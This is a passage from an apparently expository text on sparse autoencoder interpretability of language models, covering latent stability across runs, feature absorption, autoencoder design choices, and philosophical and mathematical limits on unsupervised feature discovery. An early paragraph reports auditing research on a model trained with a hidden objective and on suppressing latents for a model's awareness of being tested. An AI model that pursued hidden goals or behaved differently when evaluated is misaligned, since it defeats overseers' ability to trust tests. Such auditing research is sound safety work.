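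These comparisons measure what the designer gives up by not choosing the targets. A probe for harmful requests learns from examples of them, whereas an autoencoder may have no latent that matches what the developer means by "harmful". It might instead have separate latents for weapons, insults and medical poisons that together miss some harmful requests.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 that many steering tests chose the wrong latents. A latent can respond reliably to a concept in the input and still have little effect on the output. When they kept only latents with a suitable effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labels. This is a good reason to test detection and intervention separately, but choosing latents by their effects is another way of giving the method a target.

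The same year, Peng and colleagues accepted that sparse autoencoders are often poor tools for acting on known concepts, but argued that they remain useful for discovering unknown ones. People can use an autoencoder to find a possible concept that nobody has labelled, then test it with other methods.

Developers use latents in much this way when they audit models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it. Their methods included searching sparse autoencoder latents, probing the model's behaviour and examining its training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoder contributed. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also suppressed latents that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested and checked whether it then behaved worse. In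 such an audit, a latent's description is a hypothesis, and suppressing the latent gives some evidence about whether the feature affects behaviour.

### Building the features into the model

A sparse autoencoder describes a finished model, and that model can still use information that the latents miss. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman avoided this problem in 2023 with codebook features. They added codebooks to a language model's layers and continued its training, so that each activation became the sum of a few codes from a larger list. Several codes can win at once, as in a k-winner autoencoder, but here the model's later layers receive only the winning codes, so each code is part of the computation.

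Tamkin and colleagues found that models performed only modestly worse under this restriction, and that activating particular codes could change the topic of the text the models wrote. Because later layers depend on the codes, an intervention changes the model's own representation, not an approximation of it. Any one code may still not have a simple meaning.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) named the concepts before training. Their company, Guide Labs, extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. It then trained an 8-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, to pass information through directions assigned to those concepts. The company reports that the model's average benchmark scores are within about 10% of those of similar open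 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

People still have to measure how the model uses each named direction, as with the image networks whose units had assigned classes. The list also can't cover everything in the text, so the model has other representations for unknown concepts, which people again have to interpret from examples.

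## How much sparse autoencoder features depend on the run and the settings

Researchers can check whether a latent reflects the language model or only the autoencoder's training by retraining the autoencoder on the same model with one change, such as a different seed, number of latents or text.

### Training twice with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two k-winner autoencoders on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights.

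Latent numbers don't correspond between runs, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with a different latent in the other run so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance, because the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

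The two runs shared only 42% of their latents. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had about 131,000 latents each and shared 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine runs on Pythia 160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it activates. Its partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. On average, latents shared by more runs had more accurate descriptions.

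The low overlap was surprising because *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust across two seeds, and earlier comparisons on GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90% of their latents. Those autoencoders were smaller and used a penalty on active latents instead of a fixed number of winners. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared fewer latents as the autoencoders grew, and that runs with a penalty shared more latents than runs with a fixed number of winners.

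### Comparisons with more runs

Two groups repeated the comparison in other settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M at each of several values of k. Both groups compared only the decoder directions and kept the threshold of 0.7.

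| Study | Language model | Latents | Where a similar latent had to appear | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | One other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Both of two other runs | 64% |

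The newer shares are higher, but they don't contradict the earlier results, because these autoencoders were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match. All three groups gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match.

In the GPT-2 runs, about 10% of the latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues called these latents unstable and the 52% in the table stable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

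Unstable latents more often responded to the surface of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Unstable latents also mattered less to the language model. The researchers switched off a number of stable latents, then separately switched off four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents activate less often (an average rate of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable latents). The comparison therefore removed more activations from the unstable group and, if anything, overstated its importance. Switching off the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

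Stability also distinguished a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomized GPT-2's weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found.

Two latents could point in similar directions and still respond to different text, so Lim and colleagues compared responses token by token. Matched latents responded alike, with a median correlation of 0.90, versus at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match.

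They also looked for a way to identify stable latents with less computation. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although they had expected latents with few close neighbours to recur most reliably. A simple program that used six measurements from a single run, including crowding, scored a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. The figure was 61% when using only how often a latent activates. Such a program could save researchers from training many autoencoders, though it needs some repeated runs to learn from.

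### The number of winners and the type of autoencoder

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| k winners | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| k winners | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
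| k winners | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising k improves the reconstruction but makes the latents less stable. An activation can be divided among more winners in more ways, and different runs can settle on different divisions. The number of active latents explains only part of the difference in stability, since the version with a penalty was far more stable than the k-winner version with about the same number active, although it reconstructed less well.

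Lim and colleagues saw a much sharper drop on Pythia 70M. The share of stable latents was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most latents were dead or nearly dead, and only about 16% of the active ones were stable. Counting dead latents can therefore change the stable share considerably. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out latents whose encoder and decoder weights hardly agree, many of which have collapsed during training.

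### How latents split as the autoencoder grows

The designer also chooses the number of latents, and a broad latent in a small autoencoder may split into several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Both versions are readable, and which is more useful depends on the task.

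Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) asked whether there is a size at which a sparse autoencoder finds a basic set of latents. Such a set would be unique, complete, and made up of latents that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test whether smaller autoencoders miss information, researchers added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent supplies something that was missing, and if it rises, the latent mostly repeats what the smaller autoencoder already had. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, and adding latents of this kind tended to reduce the error. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active,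 the smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 and the larger one's was 2.52. The smaller autoencoder therefore missed some information entirely and also grouped things more broadly.

Adding latents to a sparse autoencoder to find more basic concepts may produce combinations of concepts instead. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so training that rewards few active latents favours the combinations.

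Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The smaller one divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

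This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are basic. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its designers also had to choose its size and number of winners. Similar latents did appear in small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2, so they were not simply artifacts of the second autoencoder. Leask and colleagues concluded that there is no single right size and advised researchers to try several for each task. They were unsure whether basic units exist.

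### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

A general latent can also develop gaps. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It responded to most words that begin with S but not to "short", which instead activated a latent that responded to forms of that word.

A small calculation shows how training can reward this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1). Because "short" starts with S, the word's activation is (1, 1). The table compares two ways to rebuild it exactly:

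| Latent | Direction when separate | Value for "short" | Direction after absorption | Value for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Short | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

After absorption, one latent is active instead of two, and the sum of the values falls from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on active latents therefore favours absorption. In a k-winner autoencoder, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent that can reduce the error.

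Chanin and colleagues used interventions to check that this had happened in Gemma. The direction of the "short" latent contained only a small component for starting with S, but the latent responded so strongly that it supplied about as much of that component as the general latent would have. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the component for starting with S, switching off the latent had no significant effect. The specific latent therefore contained information that a person would expect to find in the general one.

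Absorption appears to happen because one concept always comes with another. In artificial data with four independent features, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers made one feature occur only in the presence of another, absorption appeared between those two but did not affect the other two.

The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. It was more common in those with more latents or fewer active ones. The best latent for a letter tended to miss many words beginning with that letter when very few latents were active, and as more were active it caught more of those words but also responded to more of the wrong ones. No setting matched a linear probe trained on labelled words.

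A person who looks only at passages where the latent is active won't see the cases it misses. Repeating the training may not expose them either, since the training objective favors absorbing the general concept in every run. A latent that seems to track deception could likewise be inactive in exactly the cases that a more specific latent covers.

### What the training data changes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of activations used to train an autoencoder and compared the results with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. But its reconstruction was close to the reference's after only 5 million. An autoencoder can therefore reach a low reconstruction error long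 before it learns the latents that more data would produce.

The choice of activations also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples of the same size chosen to be as varied as possible. Random samples gave better reconstruction, probably because they included more of the common kinds of activation. The varied samples gave latents with more accurate descriptions in 79% of the comparisons. Designers can therefore make an autoencoder look more readable by changing its data, without changing the language model.

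Text from outside sources may contain material that the language model processes unusually. Cho and colleagues proposed in 2025 training autoencoders on text that the language model itself generates, and reported that this made latents more stable across seeds. However, such text may leave out subjects that the model has learned about but seldom generates text about without a prompt.

### Each type of autoencoder assumes a shape

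*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a latent can represent a concept cleanly only if the inputs that activate it can have the same shape as the inputs that contain the concept. Each type of autoencoder allows only certain shapes, which limits the concepts researchers can find with it.

In the penalty and JumpReLU versions, a latent is active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so everything on one side of a flat boundary activates it. Suppose a model represents cold, warm and hot as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent with a threshold of 2.5 isolates hot, and one with the opposite weights can isolate cold, but no single threshold isolates warm.

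A k-winner latent must also have one of the k highest scores to activate, so the boundaries around it can be more complicated. But in the version that Gao and colleagues used, doubling the shifted activation x − b doubles every score and leaves the winners the same. If cold, warm and hot differ only in the size of x − b, they all activate the same latents. The k-winner version works best when concepts lie in different directions.

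A fixed k also suits concepts that all need the same number of latents. Some concepts may need only one direction, while earlier research found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. With k fixed, a simple input gets latents it doesn't need and a complicated one may get too few. Penalty and JumpReLU autoencoders can adjust the number of latents for each input.

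Hindupur and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data and on activations from real models. They report that the standard types missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions, and that SpaDE, a new type they designed, found some of these. Their results show that the choice of autoencoder can hide a concept. They could not measure how often this happens in a language model, because nobody has a full list of the model's concepts or their shapes. SpaDE also relies on assumptions, which its designers chose after studying concepts that people had already found.

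### Putting constraints on the latents

Restricting which latents an autoencoder can learn can make them more consistent across runs. In 2025, Fel and colleagues did this for models that process images. Each decoder direction in their archetypal autoencoder must be a weighted average of points taken from real activations, with no negative weights. This makes the latents more consistent across runs and keeps them close to things the model represents.

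The restriction can rule out a concept that never appears alone. Suppose all the activations are (1, 0) or (1, 1). Every weighted average of them has 1 as its first number, so no latent can have the direction (0, 1), even though that is the difference between the two activations. Fel and colleagues also offered a relaxed version that allows small departures from the averages.

Nested, or Matryoshka, autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption. A small group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, as must each successively larger group that contains it. If the first group has no latent for "short", its latent for "starts with S" has to respond to that word. Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that this design led to less absorption but somewhat worse reconstruction. The designer sets the group sizes, and so how common a concept must be to get a latent in an early group.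 A rare but important concept may end up in the last group, where absorption is still possible.

A related design nests the number of winners instead of the number of latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with k at 64, this design raised the share of stable features from 52.2% to 71.6%, while the explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

Some researchers train an autoencoder on text about a single topic to find rare concepts that a general autoencoder would miss, as Muhamed, Diab and Smith proposed in 2024. An autoencoder trained on medical text can use its latents for symptoms and drugs instead of football and cookery. However, researchers can't tell whether those latents are specific to medicine without testing them on other text. A latent that seems to represent discharge from hospital might also respond to text about batteries discharging. Researchers also have to know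 which topic matters before they train the autoencoder.

*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement for the inputs that activate a feature to lie close together. When applied to the word representations of BERT, an older language model, this method produced features for years, family relations and place names, while a version that only banned negative values produced almost none that matched such categories. The requirement discourages features whose examples are far apart in the model's representation, even if a person could see what they have in common.

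Labelled dictionaries, such as the one in Guide Labs' language model, give the designer the most control. The names don't change between runs, but the named directions can't be used to find a concept that isn't in the dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near copies, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable latents. The method imposes no concepts, but it requires training several autoencoders first and discards unusual latents that may be correct.

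### Unstable latents as different maps of the same model

Latents that differ between runs could be accurate descriptions of the same structure, just as two accurate maps can divide a country into provinces or river basins. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make this argument for concepts that vary continuously. They found smooth curves and surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday gradually changed the model's predictions, so the model appears to use this structure.

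An autoencoder covers such a curve with several latents, each responding to part of it. One run might have a latent for each day, and another might have latents for the start of the week, midweek and the weekend. Both would cover the same circle, although few of their latents would match.

The divisions also depend on k. Bhalla and colleagues used artificial data in which each input combined a few curved structures, and found that a compact group of latents captured each structure best when k was about 4. When k was lower, unrelated structures shared latents, and when it was higher, many overlapping latents responded to each point. The researchers found mixtures of these patterns in real autoencoders, so describing a single latent could miss the structure it belonged to.

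The similarity measure compares latents in pairs, so it can miss that a latent in one run is a combination of several latents in another. Suppose one run has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has one along (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The new latent's similarity to each of the others is only 0.58, below the threshold of 0.7, although the three together can reproduce it exactly.

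Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Almost every run recovered the 80, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane still matched across runs better than chance. The unstable latents of different runs also occupied similar regions in GPT-2.

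That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the region in GPT-2 is large. By the researchers' measure, it has more than 450 dimensions, about 60% as many as the whole activation space. Two runs could agree on such a region and still contain individual latents that mean nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

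If the regions are more reliable than the latents, researchers can look for them directly. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided a model's activations into groups of dimensions without labels. They tested the groups on parts of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had worked out. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how far the effect was confined to one group. On a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly, their groups averaged 0.71 and random groups 0.21. A group might represent "previous word" as a whole, so people would still need to find out how it represents each particular word.

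To test whether two sets of latents describe the same thing in different ways, researchers could use the latents of one run to rebuild what a group of latents in the other contributes. They would then substitute the rebuilt version and check on new text whether the language model behaves the same. Switching off the corresponding group in each run should also have the same effect. Random groups of equal size would provide a baseline, since enough directions can rebuild almost anything. A second control would repeat the test on a language model with random weights.

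Each latent has to be tested separately, because the description of one, such as the latent for country names in court citations, could be accurate even if no other run contains that latent. Tests would have to show that the description predicts how the latent responds to new citations and to near misses, such as country names in ordinary news. They would also have to show that switching the latent off changes the language model's predictions more in citations than elsewhere.

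## Whether structure can be found without a designer's assumptions

A new seed or a different number of winners can change a sparse autoencoder's latents considerably, which raises the question of whether any method could find structure in data without its designer's assumptions. Philosophers have argued that competing units depend on meanings that people supply, and mathematicians have proved that some assumptions are unavoidable. There are still practical reasons to train without targets, despite both arguments.

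### The case for leaving the categories open

A list of categories limits what a network can find. Golub and colleagues' four-unit map largely separated the two lineages of ALL, but a classifier trained only to separate ALL from AML would have had no separate outputs for those lineages.

A list of concepts to look for also reflects what its author expects. In AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), the researcher Mara Graziani says that when people check whether a trained network uses concepts they name, they tend to ask about those they already have in mind and overlook others that matter. She compares this to the experimenter bias that Rosenthal and Fode demonstrated in 1963, when students who believed their rats were good at mazes recorded better results than students who believed theirs were bad, although the rats did not differ. Graziani adds that nobody can list every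 possible concept, and that in biology and chemistry the relevant concepts may be hard to define.

Her team instead looked for the directions along which a layer's responses vary most over the training images. They ranked the directions by how strongly each affects the network's output, then adjusted them so that each represented a single concept. In a network that classifies photographs, they found directions for zebra stripes, the tyres of police vans and the glossy reflections of bubbles.

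Graziani notes that these concepts agree with earlier findings, which is a good sign for the method but doesn't show that it can find a concept nobody expected. The team also assumed that important concepts lie near directions of large variation, and a person still had to recognise the stripes as stripes. Expectations can therefore still affect how someone names a feature. A prediction test can expose a wrong name, but a concept missing from a list of targets may never be found.

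### Taddeo and Floridi's objection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning for the computer itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He proposed connecting names to things through feature detectors, some innate and others learned from sensory input, and suggested that neural networks could do the learning.

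Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected them all. They required a solution to meet the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, an artificial agent may have its own abilities to compute and perceive, but it may not start with built-in meanings or get them later from anyone who already understands them.

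They imagine a robot called PERC, which has a camera and is meant to form the category "quadruped animal" by itself. If PERC's network learns from targets, the trainer has supplied the category. They argue that competing units "still need to have built-in biases and feature-detectors" to reach the desired output. A person must also check whether the groups make sense. Using one particular horse as a prototype for all horses would not help PERC either, because nothing about a white horse shows whether its colour or its four legs should count.

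How much this proves depends on what "desired output" means. A designer who wants units for one particular distinction may have to supply that distinction, as Rumelhart and Zipser did when they added a cue for the orientation of lines. But their units for neighbouring points had no built-in detector for either half of the grid, and the researchers would have accepted other divisions. Those units were biased to respond to overlap, but that bias is computational rather than semantic. Taddeo and Floridi's condition allows computation, so they would need to show that the biases are semantic, not only that they exist.

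People need to check the groups partly because they don't know what the network has found. A pool can separate cherries from bananas without anyone checking. But if the designer rejects groups that make no sense and trains again with other settings, the designer's categories indirectly influence the result, as labels did with SoftHebb.

### Meaning for the network and meaning for a reader

Taddeo and Floridi asked whether symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. That is a separate question from whether people can read a network's features. People can read a thermometer, although the reading means nothing to the thermometer. The last speaker of a language may write a diary that nobody else can read, although it means a great deal to the writer.

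In a later paper, *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) wrote that it is a mistake to assign meaning to a feature detector. He also accepted that a robot that could do everything people do might still lack meanings of its own. On this view, a unit could pass all five tests of a readable feature and still be only an accurate detector.

Harnad was replying to *Symbol Grounding* (Christiansen and Chater, 1993), which argues that a network's internal states mirror the structure of its coded input, not the things in the world that the input stands for. Since the programmer usually prepares the coding, someone can always interpret it differently. In the fruit network, the four lines stand for red, round, yellow and long. If the programmer declared that they stood for fever, rash, cough and headache, the cherry unit would detect patients with a fever or a rash, with no change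 to its weights.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the unit means "cherry" to the network, but less so for a reader, who knows how the designer coded the data and can allow for it. When the input comes straight from a camera or microphone, it also has a physical link to the world, which renaming the lines doesn't change. Harnad wanted this kind of link. His ideal robot would keep picking out cats whether or not anyone interpreted its symbols.

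Christiansen and Chater also describe a problem about error. Suppose a unit responds to people and, at night, to some patterns of shadows. If the unit's meaning is whatever it responds to, then it means "person or pattern of shadows", and it never makes a mistake. They consider two ways to avoid this:

- The meaning could depend only on what the unit responded to during training. But any finite set of training examples fits many concepts that differ elsewhere, including "person not in camouflage".
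- The meaning could depend only on clear cases, such as people seen in daylight. But daylight is the best condition only if the concept is "person". For "person or pattern of shadows", night would be better, so choosing the clear cases requires knowing the concept already.

The cherry unit that wins for a golf ball raises the same difficulty. Its response is an error if the unit detects cherries, but correct if it detects things that are "red or round". To read the unit, a person only needs to find which of these concepts better predicts its responses to new objects, not which one it truly has.

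Harnad thought error was a practical matter, and gave the example of people who live on mushrooms. Anyone who eats a toadstool falls ill, and the illness corrects how they sort mushrooms. A competitive pool on its own gets no such correction.

### Replies to the zero-commitment condition

In their 2007 paper *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi proposed that a robot's symbols could get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions, such as following a wall.

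Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that this solution can't meet their condition either. Using a symbol rightly or wrongly requires some standard of success. If the robot has goals, somebody built that standard in. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and we have no reason to credit it with meanings. Müller adds that the condition seems to exclude the way meaning could have developed in animals, which inherit their goals through evolution.

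Krystyna Bielecka criticised the same solution because its symbols can't misrepresent anything. She argued that symbols that can't be wrong are useless to the robot, so there is no clear reason to ground them.

Müller's argument weakens the case against competitive learning in particular. If no system can meet the condition, failing to meet it does not distinguish a competitive network from any other system, including an animal. He recommends working on the easier problem of explaining and reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in computers.

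The debate has since moved to language models. Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that only referential grounding, a direct connection to things in the world, matters for whether a language model's internal vectors have meaning. Links between words, or between a word and a body of knowledge, are not enough. A researcher can test the description of a latent for country names in court citations without taking a side in this debate, because the test depends only on when the latent responds.

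### When every property counts equally

Taddeo and Floridi's remark about the white horse has a mathematical counterpart. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct objects are equally similar. People call this the ugly duckling theorem because, by this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof treats a property as a list of the objects that have it. With three objects there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible lists, since each object is either on the list or off it.

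| Objects that have the property | Swan A | Swan B | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swan A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swan B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Duckling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swan A and swan B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swan A and duckling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swan B and duckling | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two swans share two properties, the one that only they have and the one that all three animals have. Swan A and the duckling also share two, and so do swan B and the duckling. The same reasoning works for any number of objects. If a pair shares a property, both are on the list of objects that have it, and each other object may be on the list or not. With n objects, every pair therefore shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ properties, or a quarter of them.

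A competitive network would have no basis for grouping the animals under this coding. If each row of the table were an input line, every animal would switch on four lines and share two of them with each of the others. A network with two units could group any two of the animals together, depending on the random seed.

Treating "white" as a real property and "swan A or the duckling" as an unreal one is the kind of bias that the theorem shows to be necessary. Even a small preference is enough to make the swans the most similar pair. If the property that only the swans share counted twice, the swans would have three properties in common and the other pairs would still have two. The psychologists Murphy and Medin pointed out in 1985 that limiting the properties to sensible ones doesn't remove the need to choose. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than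 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end.

The theorem rules out a purely logical reason for preferring one choice of features over another, but it does not show that all choices are equally good. The philosopher David Stamos has argued that people's sense of similarity evolved because it is useful, and that someone who refused to group a new tiger with other tigers would probably be eaten. A designer who codes animals by their legs and feathers has a bias, but the bias may suit the purpose.

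### Three reasonable demands that conflict

Suppose the designer has already chosen a measure of distance, so some objects are closer together than others. One might hope that the distances alone would then determine the groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers any procedure that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a way of grouping them. He states three properties that such a procedure might be expected to have:

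- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in metres or miles.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of grouping the points, there are some distances that produce it.
- **Consistency:** if points in the same group move closer together, or stay as they are, and points in different groups move further apart, or stay as they are, then the groups remain the same.

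No clustering procedure for two or more points can have all three properties of richness, consistency and scale invariance. Richness means that for some set of distances, d, the procedure puts every point in its own group. Making any of these distances larger only moves points in different groups further apart, so by consistency every point stays alone. Now take any other set of distances and multiply them all by a number large enough to make each one larger than its counterpart in d. The procedure must leave every point alone at these larger distances, and by scale invariance it must do the same at the original ones. It therefore never puts two points together, which contradicts richness.

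The proof relies on the grouping in which every point is alone. Excluding that grouping as an unfair case would not make the other demands compatible, because Kleinberg also proved that a procedure with scale invariance and consistency can never produce two groupings where one is a finer division of the other.

Any two of the properties are compatible, so a designer has to choose which one to give up. A pool with a fixed number of units lacks richness, because two units can't produce three groups whatever the distances are. K-means also violates consistency when there are enough points.

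Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the conflict comes mostly from how Kleinberg stated consistency. Moving the points within each group closer together and the groups farther apart should not make a grouping worse, but a different grouping may then be even better. Kleinberg's version requires the clustering method to keep the original grouping anyway.

One of their measures, called weakest link, shows the difference. For two points in the same group, it finds the chain of points within the group that connects them with the shortest possible longest step. A grouping's score is the longest step any pair needs, divided by the shortest distance between two groups, so lower is better. Suppose three pairs of points lie on a line at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21, and the last pair then moves to 1,000 and 1,001.

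| Grouping | Score before the move | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, one for each pair | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Two groups, with the first two pairs together | 9/9 = 1 | 9/989 = 0.009 |

The grouping into three fits no worse after the move, but a grouping into two now fits better. Kleinberg's consistency would forbid the change from three to two. Ackerman and Ben-David require only that the score of the original grouping not get worse. They prove that this weaker requirement is compatible with scale invariance and with a version of richness that excludes the two trivial groupings, every point alone and all points together.

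*Clustering Redemption* similarly objects that Kleinberg's consistency condition doesn't let a group split when its points move closer together. Suppose four points at 0, 4, 8 and 12 form one group, then move to 0, 0.1, 4 and 4.1. No distance between them has grown, so consistency requires them to remain one group, even though it would be natural to see two.

These replies show that a coherent theory of clustering is possible, but they don't give a neutral way to choose the groups. Ackerman and Ben-David describe several measures that meet their requirements. One, weakest link, favours groups that form unbroken chains, however long. Another compares each point's distance to the nearest group's representative with its distance to the second nearest, which favours compact groups. The two measures can disagree on data containing a long, thin curve, so the designer has to decide what sort of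 group to look for.

### Independent factors

Some researchers want a network to separate the factors that vary independently in its data, instead of sorting the inputs into groups. For example, if a disc varies in size and brightness across a set of pictures, a readable network would have one unit for size and one for brightness. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the method.

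The simplest case has two independent factors, a and b, that each follow the same bell curve centred on zero. From these, define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A cloud of points from two such bell curves is perfectly round, so it looks the same after the rotation, and u and v are also independent bell curves. A network that uses u and v can therefore account for the same pictures equally well. But if a disc's size rises by 1 while its brightness stays the same, both u and v rise by 0.71, so neither one measures size or brightness alone. No number of unlabelled pictures could show which pair the person had in mind.

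The factors need not follow bell curves. The proof first stretches each factor so that it follows one, then rotates the axes and reverses the stretching. This gives new independent factors with the same distribution as the old ones, and each new factor depends on all the old ones.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice. They used six existing methods, all of which compress an image into a few numbers, rebuild it from them, and add a penalty meant to keep the numbers independent. They trained each method on seven sets of images whose true factors were known, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 networks. The seed and the penalty strength often affected the scores more than the choice of method did, and the seed alone could make a network with a poor setting score higher than one with a good setting.

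They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, which is a serious problem when the factors in the data are unknown. They also found no clear evidence that a network with better-separated factors needed fewer labelled examples to learn a later task. They asked researchers to state the assumptions and supervision that a method relies on and to show what it gains from separating the factors, but they did not conclude that such learning is hopeless.

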